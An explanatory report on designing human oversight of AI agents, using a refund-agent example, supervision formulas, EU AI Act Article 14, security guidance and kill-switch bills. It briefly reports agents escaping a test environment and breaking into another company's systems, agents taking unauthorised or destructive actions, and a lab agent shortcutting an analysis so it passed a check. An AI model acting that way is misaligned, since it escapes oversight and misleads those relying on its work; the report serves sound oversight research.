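The phone number in the payment agent's email helps a supplier only if someone answers who can find the run and has the authority to put the account on hold. So user-experience (UX) strategy, which is planning how a whole product or service will work for its users, has to cover the staff behind an agent as well as its screens. A company needs to decide who sets the agent's limits, who watches it, who handles the cases it can't settle, who may stop it, and who restores the work afterwards.

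### A map for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs ten copies of a refund agent. Together they receive 60 requests an hour, pay 50 and pass the other ten to a person. People would need similar roles around an insurer's claims agent.

| Stage | What the agents do | Who is in charge | What that person hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Nothing yet | The refund policy manager, who allows refunds of up to $200 without a person | The limits, to an engineer who enforces them in the harness |
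| Normal running | Pay refunds within the limits | The shift lead, who watches all ten agents | Any alert, to whoever can act on it |
| Exception | Hold one refund and carry on with others | One of three case workers, who decides the case | The decision, to the agent; any pattern, to the shift lead |
| Incident | Nothing, because someone has stopped them | The shift lead | The list of refunds, to the payments clerk; the fault, to the engineer |
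| Manual recovery | Nothing | The shift lead, while case workers issue refunds by hand and the clerk corrects wrong ones | A handoff note, to the next shift |
| Restart | Prepare refunds for a case worker to release | The policy manager, who approves the restart | Control, to the shift lead once the results look right |

The first row is easy to leave to whoever installs the software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that designers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately rather than let it grow with the agent's abilities. In the shop, the $200 limit should have a named owner who can explain and change it.

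At 10:05 one morning, the delivery company changes a code in its tracking data. The agents start reading "label printed" as "parcel returned" and refund customers who still have the goods. At 10:41 a case worker gets an odd exception in which a customer asks how to return shoes that the shop has already refunded. She presses stop, but by then the agents have issued 30 refunds worth $2,400 in 36 minutes.

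Requests keep arriving at one a minute. A person needs six minutes to handle one by hand, so keeping up would take six people. The three case workers can clear 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 120 after four hours. The shop should decide before any incident whether to borrow staff, take urgent cases first, or tell customers to expect a delay. If it waits until 10:41, the shift lead will have to invent a policy while running the recovery.

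### Who may stop the agents

Anyone on the map may stop the agents, but only the policy manager may restart them. A needless stop costs much less than a missed fault. Suppose the case worker's suspicions are right one time in ten, and the shift lead needs twenty minutes to check them. A needless stop delays 20 requests, which might cost the shop $20 in extra calls. A missed fault lets the agents pay about $1,300 in wrong refunds over the same period. The expected cost is $18 if the case worker stops the agents and $130 if she lets them carry on, so she should stop them even though she will usually be wrong.

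The person who can stop the agents may be reluctant to do so, because nine times out of ten she will have interrupted everyone for nothing. If the shop pays her by the number of cases closed, or raises needless stops at her appraisal, she will wait until she is sure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding good oversight, and not letting anyone oversee an agent if they benefit when its output is approved. If needless stops become too frequent, the shop can give staff better evidence or let them pause one agent instead of ten, whereas blaming the person who pressed the button would mostly discourage others from pressing it.

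In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies often make users responsible for an agent without giving them the means to supervise it. They use an existing term, "moral crumple zone", for a person better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. The dispute over the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to user error, raised a similar issue.

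Passi and Singh say oversight needs knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention. In the products they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of an agent's work. They ask organisations to specify who can halt a process, revoke credentials, require a rerun, inspect the trace, escalate a concern, and contest a result. Those people also need time, training and staffing, so it is not enough to add these duties to the job description of a shift lead who already has a full day's work.

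### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.

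Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. On this view, new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting.

Users' reasons for interrupting agents partly support this view. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% users had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. These users were clearly following the work. None of the five common reasons was that the agent was about to do damage, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Someone can be good at directing a task and still miss a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's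 paid testers did.

Part of the increase may also come from the settings, because users without approval prompts can object only by interrupting, while others can refuse a prompt. If the interruption rate were fixed for each kind of session, it would have to be about 1% with prompts and 21% with auto-approval to produce both of Anthropic's overall figures. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so users' tasks or habits probably changed too. Separate rates for the two kinds of session would help to settle this.

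Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. They are also unusually heavy users. The auto-approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, even experienced users did not intervene in more than 90% of turns. The data don't show whether users watched those turns and found them acceptable or were away while they ran. Judging supervision would require knowing how many harmful actions users stopped in time and how many they let through.

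During the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, which pushed new users towards checking each step. Automated review of actions is now the default, so new users see few prompts from the start, and the 20% figure no longer describes how people begin. It is unclear whether people who have never approved actions one by one will learn when to interrupt.

Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because developers can run tests and compare versions before releasing anything, whereas a refund can't be tested this way. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool requests in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

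### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have a formula for this number, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it in terms of neglect time (NT), how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the effort of each interaction, which can be treated as interaction time (IT):

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

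While one robot works alone, the person has time to deal with NT / IT others. The "+ 1" accounts for the robot the person has just dealt with.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested a version of the formula in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people raced for prizes, each with 18 robots available. Players kept an average of 1.5 robots active at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots planned a way round obstacles. The second average fell to 4.0 on a smaller display that required scrolling.

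Two of their observations apply directly to agents. Players often stepped in before a robot got stuck, because they saw trouble coming or did not trust it. Estimates based on how long a robot could run alone were therefore too high, so a team should measure how long its staff actually leave an agent alone. Besides giving commands, a person also has to work out which robot needs help, remember what it was doing, and solve its problem.

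Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT), when a machine needs help but the person is busy with another or hasn't noticed:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In a simulation of unmanned aircraft, the estimated number of aircraft an operator could handle fell by up to 67% when the estimate included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not realised that an aircraft needed them. Even when the aircraft were so automated that operators handled only exceptions, including the waits lowered the estimate by 36%.

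The next table applies both formulas to the refund agents. During the incident, the agents need help more often and each case takes longer to understand.

| | Calm running | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent runs unattended for | 57 min | 6 min |
| Each intervention takes | 3 min | 8 min |
| Each agent waits for | 3 min | 4 min |
| Fan-out without waiting | 20 | 1.75 |
| Fan-out with waiting | 10.5 | 1.5 |

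One person can handle the exceptions from ten agents on a calm day, but during the incident the same ten agents would need seven people. Since the shop can't find six more people within a minute, a design should make it easy to pause nine agents instead. If the case worker in the example had been unsure about stopping everything, she could have paused nine agents and examined the tenth.

The estimate is an upper limit. It assumes, among other things, that the person spends every minute intervening, but Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Limiting the person to 70% would reduce the calm figure from 20 to 14, assuming no waits. The formula also counts an intervention as a success even if the person made the wrong decision.

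It also assumes that the agents are alike and fail independently, which is the assumption least likely to hold in an incident. The changed tracking code affects all ten agents at once. If each needs eight minutes of one person's time, the last waits 72 minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar warning about robots that learn physical tasks. It estimates from measurements of single robots that ten would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. Those averages don't limit how many robots might raise an alert at once or how long each would wait.

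Developers' habits suggest that people can run far fewer agents at once when the work is demanding. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran about three sessions, and the most any of them had ordinarily tried was eight. One who ran five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

### Exception queues

When several agents need the same person, somebody has to decide which case comes first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation mathematically in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* In each period, an agent can search the records for a missing fact or work on other parts of its task, and it can also ask the person a question. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time.

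They proved that no rule that scores each question separately always finds the best order, because answering one question makes the others wait. An agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking early, since the person may answer while it does that work. If the agent finds the answer first, it should withdraw the question. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 small simulated cases, it reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that people always answer correctly, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with a tired person in the middle of an incident.

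The shop can use a simpler rule. If every waiting case has come to a halt and all take equally long, the case worker should first take the one whose delay costs most. If they take different times, she can divide each case's cost per minute of delay by the minutes it needs and start with the highest result. Suppose one case takes ten minutes and costs $3 for each minute of delay, while another takes two minutes and costs $1. The second scores higher (0.5 against 0.3), and taking it first brings the total cost of delay to $38 instead of $42. Deadlines override this rule. If the payment company sends a batch at 4:00 pm, a wrong refund in that batch comes first.

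Routine exceptions, such as questions about a missing receipt, can wait for a batch. The software engineer Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, advises reviewing several agents' work in one sitting, because coming back to each one cold takes more effort. But cases of possible harm need a separate queue that someone checks immediately. In a batch, the case about the shoes could easily have waited an hour while the agents paid another 50 refunds.

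A queue of exceptions also needs a limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review, and notes that this can exist unnoticed long before anything fails. The shop could make its agents stop taking new requests when 15 exceptions are waiting, which would take one person 45 minutes to clear.

Some companies adjust how many cases their agents escalate to suit the number of staff available. Wang, Liu and Wang mention the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can change when staff are short. This keeps the queue manageable on a busy day. In an incident, however, slowing the agents down would be safer, because letting them settle more cases alone gives them more freedom just when people have least time to notice mistakes.

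### Handoff notes

An agent that passes a case to a person should state the customer's request, what it found, what it has already done, and the one question it can't settle. If it leaves out what it has already done, the case worker may issue a refund that the agent has already sent.

Handoffs between people matter more as an incident goes on. At 2:00 pm the shop's first shift might leave this note:

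> The refund agents have been off since 10:41 am, and only Priya Nair can approve a restart. The delivery company changed a tracking code, and the agents took "label printed" to mean "parcel returned". Tom Reyes is working on a fix. The agents issued 30 refunds ($2,400) after the change. We have checked 12 and cancelled the 5 that were wrong. The other 18 need to be checked before 4:00 pm, when the payment company sends the money. We don't know whether the agents also returned loyalty points by mistake. There are 100 customers waiting. We clear 30 requests an hour, and 60 new ones arrive each hour. Marcus Bell is in charge from 2:00 pm.

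The harness can fill in the counts in the handoff note, but the outgoing lead has to add any suspicions she hasn't confirmed. The note names one person in charge, because two leads who each think the other is watching the 4:00 pm deadline will miss it. Marcus should repeat the deadline and the restart rule back to her before she leaves.

Each count should also link to the records behind it. The developers in the study by Long and colleagues had trouble recovering the context of their own sessions after an interruption, and Marcus never had that context. The researchers recommend pairing an overview with a quick way to get back to the evidence.

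### Keeping skills alive

A case worker who handles only exceptions gradually stops doing ordinary refunds, but she needs that experience to recognise a bad one. Passi and Singh saw the value of such experience in a biology laboratory that was testing agents. An agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and combining the averages. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps, and they recognised it because they knew how the analysis should be done.

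The laboratory examined traces after each run and was not handling live emergencies, so its experience shows how much expertise a review requires, not how people perform under pressure. But if a calm review needs an expert, a review during an incident probably does too.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down this expertise ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who delegate a task have fewer chances to look for evidence, doubt a conclusion or solve the problem themselves. They come to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan. The paper also describes a feedback loop that arises if developers train agents on users' approvals. Tired users who approve fluent explanations would then teach the agents to produce more of them.

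Their evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the slogan suggests. It includes older automation research, programmers' reports, and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. None of it tracks people supervising agents over months to measure whether they get worse at catching failures. *The Oversight Fallacy* is not independent support, because Passi is an author of both. Still, Bainbridge made the same prediction about plant operators four decades ago, and practising the underlying work takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the harm turns out to be modest.

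Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. They also agree that better displays help, but don't think displays will solve the problem, because no display can remove the fatigue of a long session or supply knowledge that the supervisor has lost.

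The arrangement of people's work can still matter as agents become more reliable. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent. The total number of missed errors can still fall. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors a year and its supervisors catch 60. A better version makes ten, but the supervisors, now out of practice, catch only three. Missed errors fall from 40 to seven, while the chance that any given error gets through rises from 40% to 70%. A company could lose the benefit if it lets the agent take actions that can do more damage because it seldom fails.

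Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. The shop could send 12 of its 600 daily requests to its three case workers to handle from start to finish. At six minutes per request, this would take 72 minutes a day, or 24 minutes per worker. If the workers record their decisions before seeing what an agent would have done, the shop can also use those decisions to check the agents. People would still need drills to prepare for the pace of an incident.

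The paper also suggests planting known errors to see whether supervisors notice them, and giving a break or retraining to those who miss several. It warns that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results in appraisals. That would undermine the promise not to penalise people for stopping an agent, since staff who fear the test may respond by stopping everything.

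### What delegation saves

Higher output is a strong reason to delegate work to agents. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than other customers, though some of that gap may reflect differences in who chose the mode. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Requiring people to approve every step would lose much of this benefit and, judging by the tester experiment, add little safety.

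Passi and Singh also don't ask people to review every action, and they accept that doing so would remove most of an agent's practical value. Anthropic says that people need to be "in a position to intervene when it matters". The disagreement is over whether people are in that position now. Interruption rates can't settle this, and neither can output figures, which leave out the damage from a failure that nobody could handle.

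Refunds at the shop once occupied six people. With the agents, exceptions take half of one person's time and practice takes about an eighth, so the shop could in principle move five people to other work permanently. If it does, the remaining person will be able to handle only ten of the 60 requests that arrive each hour when the agents are off. If it keeps three people in practice and gives them other customer work on calm days, they can handle half the requests. Keeping all six in practice would prevent a backlog, but each of the extra three would need to practice for 24 minutes a day and leave their other work during an incident. The number of people to keep in practice depends mainly on how long the agents might be off and how long customers can wait for their money.

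## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on the subject, does not ordinarily cover an agent that pays refunds, so the refund shop can decide how many people to keep in practice. Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that selects job applicants, assesses people for loans, grades students, helps to run critical infrastructure or serves as a safety part in products such as machinery. If the shop used an agent to sort job applications, Article 14 would cover that agent.

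### Article 14 as a list of interface requirements

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a high-risk system to have interface tools that let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The system's developer (the provider) either builds them in or identifies them for the organisation using the system (the deployer) to put in place. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The last column below is an interpretation of how these apply to an agent that reads job applications and emails the candidates it rejects.

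| Clause | What the person must be able to do | What the hiring agent's interface might need |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | A list of what the agent can reach, and a live count of rejections compared with a normal day |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias) | "Not checked" beside any claim without evidence |
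| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | The line in the application that led to each rejection |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to handle one candidate by hand, and a delay before emails go out |
| (e) | Intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state | A stop that works outside the model, and a closing procedure |

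Clauses (a) and (c) are about whether the controls are intelligible, and (d) and (e) are about whether they are actionable. Article 14 doesn't require the controls to be reachable from another device, and it sets no time limit for stopping the system. If the agent sends 20 rejection emails a minute and takes ten minutes to stop, 200 more candidates get one. The provider could argue that the stop button complies because it eventually works, but a regulator could reply that nobody can oversee such a system "effectively".

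Clause (b) is the easiest to meet without achieving its purpose. A provider could put a warning about over-reliance on the first screen, but the survey by Wu and colleagues gives little reason to expect such warnings to work.

Under clause (d), the recruiter can reverse a rejection in the shop's records, but she can stop the email only if the harness has not yet sent it.

Article 14 does not define the "safe state" in clause (e). A safe state resembles the controlled halt that the machine standards allow. Its meaning differs between agents, so somebody has to define it for each agent before it runs. For the hiring agent, it might mean that the agent sends no more emails, undecided applications stay open, and the recruiter can see which candidates have already been notified.

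Paragraph 5 of the article covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, changed the timetable. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Omnibus set latest dates of December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators can change a proposal, so a team should take its deadline from the amended Act. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no change to the wording of Article 14.

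European standards bodies have been writing technical standards for the high-risk rules, and slow progress on them was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing a delay. A provider that follows an officially listed standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. The older machine standards are also useful because they cover what a stop button must do in much more detail than the Act does.

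### What the security agencies advise

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, advises organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. Dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than giving it to an agent.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. It told organisations to limit agents' access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). SC Magazine UK reports that the NCSC wants people who can intervene to monitor high-risk activities in real time. It also wants each agent to have its own identity and short-lived credentials. Formal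 guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more detailed guide in October, written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy these agents.

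The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or its ability to oversee the agent. The PocketOS deletion would probably count, but the wrong refunds at the shop probably would not, because the agents misread a code while doing their assigned task within their limits. For the customers and the payments clerk, both kinds of failure need much the same controls. NIST may later cover failures like the refunds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a new part of its general incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

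NIST asks operators to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate the enforcement, and build mechanisms that can "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". It gives no figure for "rapidly". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later practices, under which operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents accessed, and keep the logs. Pausing similar agents would have suited the refund shop, where all ten shared one fault. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also have a shutdown policy for when the monitoring fails or something tampers with it.

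The rules for restarting are stricter than those in most products. Before agents run again, operators should check that the monitors, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the decision and the risk they have accepted. Senior leaders have to be satisfied with that risk. Software therefore does much of the stopping, and people decide whether to restart. This division is sensible given the time available, since participants in a NIST workshop warned that agents may fail faster than responders can react.

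The guide also calls for a channel that affected outsiders can use to report an incident. A phone number in an agent's emails would be a simple one.

### Kill-switch bills and California's order

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which stopped them without knowing whose they were. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident when they introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its developer to take one of these steps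 after consulting two other officials. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve records.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a delay.

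Neither bill had become law by the November midterm elections. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could win very large majorities in the new Congress, but is less sure of this than of several other measures. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes such rules, would require a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

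California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September that calls for a study of a kill switch for the most advanced models but doesn't require one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that officials and outside experts had until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

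All these proposals concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. They would do little to help a mailbox owner in an emergency, because shutting down a model to save one inbox would also stop every other agent that uses it.

### *The Law of Stop*

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a question of authority sound like one of engineering. A law professor at Bar-Ilan University, Perez says that any rule about stopping a machine has to settle four things:

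- what people can technically stop, where and how fast
- who may order the stop, and over whose objection
- what evidence is enough to justify it
- whose knowledge counts in making and reviewing that decision

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator's red stop button, since anyone may press it and the danger is plain to see. But for more than twenty minutes in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught at the bottom of an escalator without pressing the marked button beside them. He later died. The button was actionable, intelligible and accessible, and nobody needed permission to press it, which suggests that people also need to believe that pressing it is their job.

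With agents, the ability to intervene and the knowledge needed to do it well are divided among several companies. Suppose a payment company notices strange refunds from a shop's agent at three in the morning. It can block its own transfers but can't stop the agent. The model's developer can cut off the model but knows nothing about the refunds. The shop could stop the agent and check the refunds, but everyone there is asleep. If the payment company gets the developer to cut off the model and the refunds turn out to be genuine, someone has to answer to the customers who didn't get their money.

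Perez finds that the AI Act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when the system may start again. The first point is a little harsh, because another article of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That at least provides a rule for naming someone inside the shop, though it does not help the payment company. In a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when to resume.

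A case from June 2026 shows what can happen without such rules. The US government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the evidence justified the order. Any customer whose agent ran on one of those models lost access to that model, whatever the agent was doing at the time.

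Perez also had two language models independently code some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. Nobody and nothing stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. Like other counts from incident databases, this one probably misses many failures that someone stopped early. When a stop would have been possible, cases involving harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene, while those involving physical harms and agents mostly lacked the technical means.

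That result is in tension with Perez's view that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem, because agents, at least, seem to need a working control first. Perez's proposals do allow for this, since they begin with a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. They would also give public authorities emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and give supervisors access to the evidence they need.

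A second set of proposals covers stops that come too late, reach only part of the system or fail. They include backup channels, ways to contain and repair the damage, and fallbacks that do not depend on AI, such as the shop's case workers issuing refunds by hand. Perez adds that the rules must consider the harm from stopping too much as well as too little. The agencies' October guide, published twelve days after the current version of the article, fills some of the gaps about evidence and restarting, but it is voluntary, so the payment company cannot use it to force anyone to act.

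### Regulating the interface itself

A regulator could also specify what users must see and be able to press. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and picked out six features that a law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it
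- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise while the agent handles sensitive material
- rules that users can set for themselves
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display showing that the agent is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still sound

Laws can require specific interface features, as several countries do with the unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The main argument for such rules is that they also force companies to change the underlying system. For example, a company can't offer a working "take over" button unless its harness can hand over the task. Feng and colleagues suggest starting with features that companies have little reason to add on their own. Many products already show the agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report the state of the sandbox.

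The proposal's weakness is that an inspector can easily check whether a feature is present, but would find it much harder to check whether it helps. The approval prompts in Anthropic's experiment worked, yet testers still approved most of the dangerous commands. Feng and colleagues acknowledge several such problems, including that the displayed reasoning may not match what the model did and that a person in watch mode may not be paying attention. They recommend testing how any rule affects users and learning from the regulation of manipulative design, including cookie-consent banners. Those banners are a discouraging example, since many people dismiss them without reading them.

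### Green's objection and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies expect of them. It argues that the policies also do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14 of the Act.

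One answer is that people in such systems do several jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes correcting errors from, among other things, keeping things running when a system fails, slowing the system down, and being accountable for it. Someone who is poor at spotting a bad recommendation may still be good at taking over after a shutdown. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who judge an algorithm's advice case by case, which is most like answering approval prompts. Noticing that an inbox is emptying and pressing a button is easier, if there is time.

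*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives another reply, listing four conditions for effective oversight: the power to affect what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. The first two are close to "actionable" and "intelligible". On this view, a company that appoints an overseer who lacks them does not meet the requirements for effective oversight.

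In the experiments on agents, Anthropic's testers behaved much as Green would predict. But people supervising a browser agent generally did better than people working alone, so human oversight can work. The replies leave Green's point about legitimacy mostly unanswered, because a company can claim to meet the four conditions without showing that it does.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it at all, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. For the hiring agent, the employer would need results from recruiters who had used the stop button on a misbehaving agent, not just a diagram with a recruiter's name beside the button. The results would have to include how many rejections went out before the agent stopped.

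## How can a team test whether its controls work?

To meet Green's demand, an employer could put recruiters in front of a hiring agent that has begun rejecting everyone and watch how they respond. A recruiter might miss the problem, use the wrong control, or use the right one too late. Her stop might halt the agent but leave a scheduled job sending emails. She might also stop the agent every day for no reason. Each problem needs a different fix, so a team should measure them separately.

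### Five measures

| Question | Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Do people notice? | Detection rate | Harmful runs in which the person reacts to the fault, divided by all harmful runs |
| Do they choose rightly? | Correct-choice rate | Of those who noticed, the share who use a control that prevents or limits the harm |
| How long do they take? | Time to effect | Time from the start of the harmful step until the last system stops acting |
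| Does the stop take effect everywhere? | Actions after the stop | New entries in the logs of the systems the agent uses |
| Do they stop needlessly? | False-stop rate | Normal runs that someone stops, divided by all normal runs |

The first four rates multiply to give the share of faults that are stopped completely and in time. If 80% of people notice a fault, 90% of those choose the right control, 85% of those act in time, and the stop then works completely in 95% of cases, that share is only 58%, even though each rate is at least 80%.

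Detection rate and false-stop rate are useful only together, because someone could get a perfect detection rate by stopping every run, or a perfect false-stop rate by stopping none. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, 20 of them harmful, and a team compares two designs for the alert.

| | Sensitive alert | Cautious alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs stopped, out of 20 | 18 (90%) | 14 (70%) |
| Normal runs stopped, out of 980 | 49 (5%) | About 10 (1%) |
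| Share of stops that were justified | 27% | 58% |

Staff will probably prefer the cautious alert because they are right more often when they act on it. The sensitive alert catches four more faults but causes 39 more needless stops. It is the better design if a missed fault does more than about ten times as much harm as a needless stop, which is likely for payments and deletions.

The last row depends heavily on how rare faults are. If half the runs in a test were harmful, the sensitive alert would be right about 95% of the time. Quoting that figure would badly mislead the people who have to respond to the alert.

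### Silent errors in *Looks Fine to Me*

Asking people whether they felt in control does not replace these tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared what people felt, what they did and what they achieved. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each did six short programming tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into their file. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained why.

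Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to pass a check before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The study distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

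Participants readily spotted the visible failures, which the software pointed out. They fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. The rate was lowest (8%) on a task where a program that combined overlapping classes in the same room also combined back-to-back classes. It was highest (75%) on a task where a program that totalled members' charges ignored their refunds.

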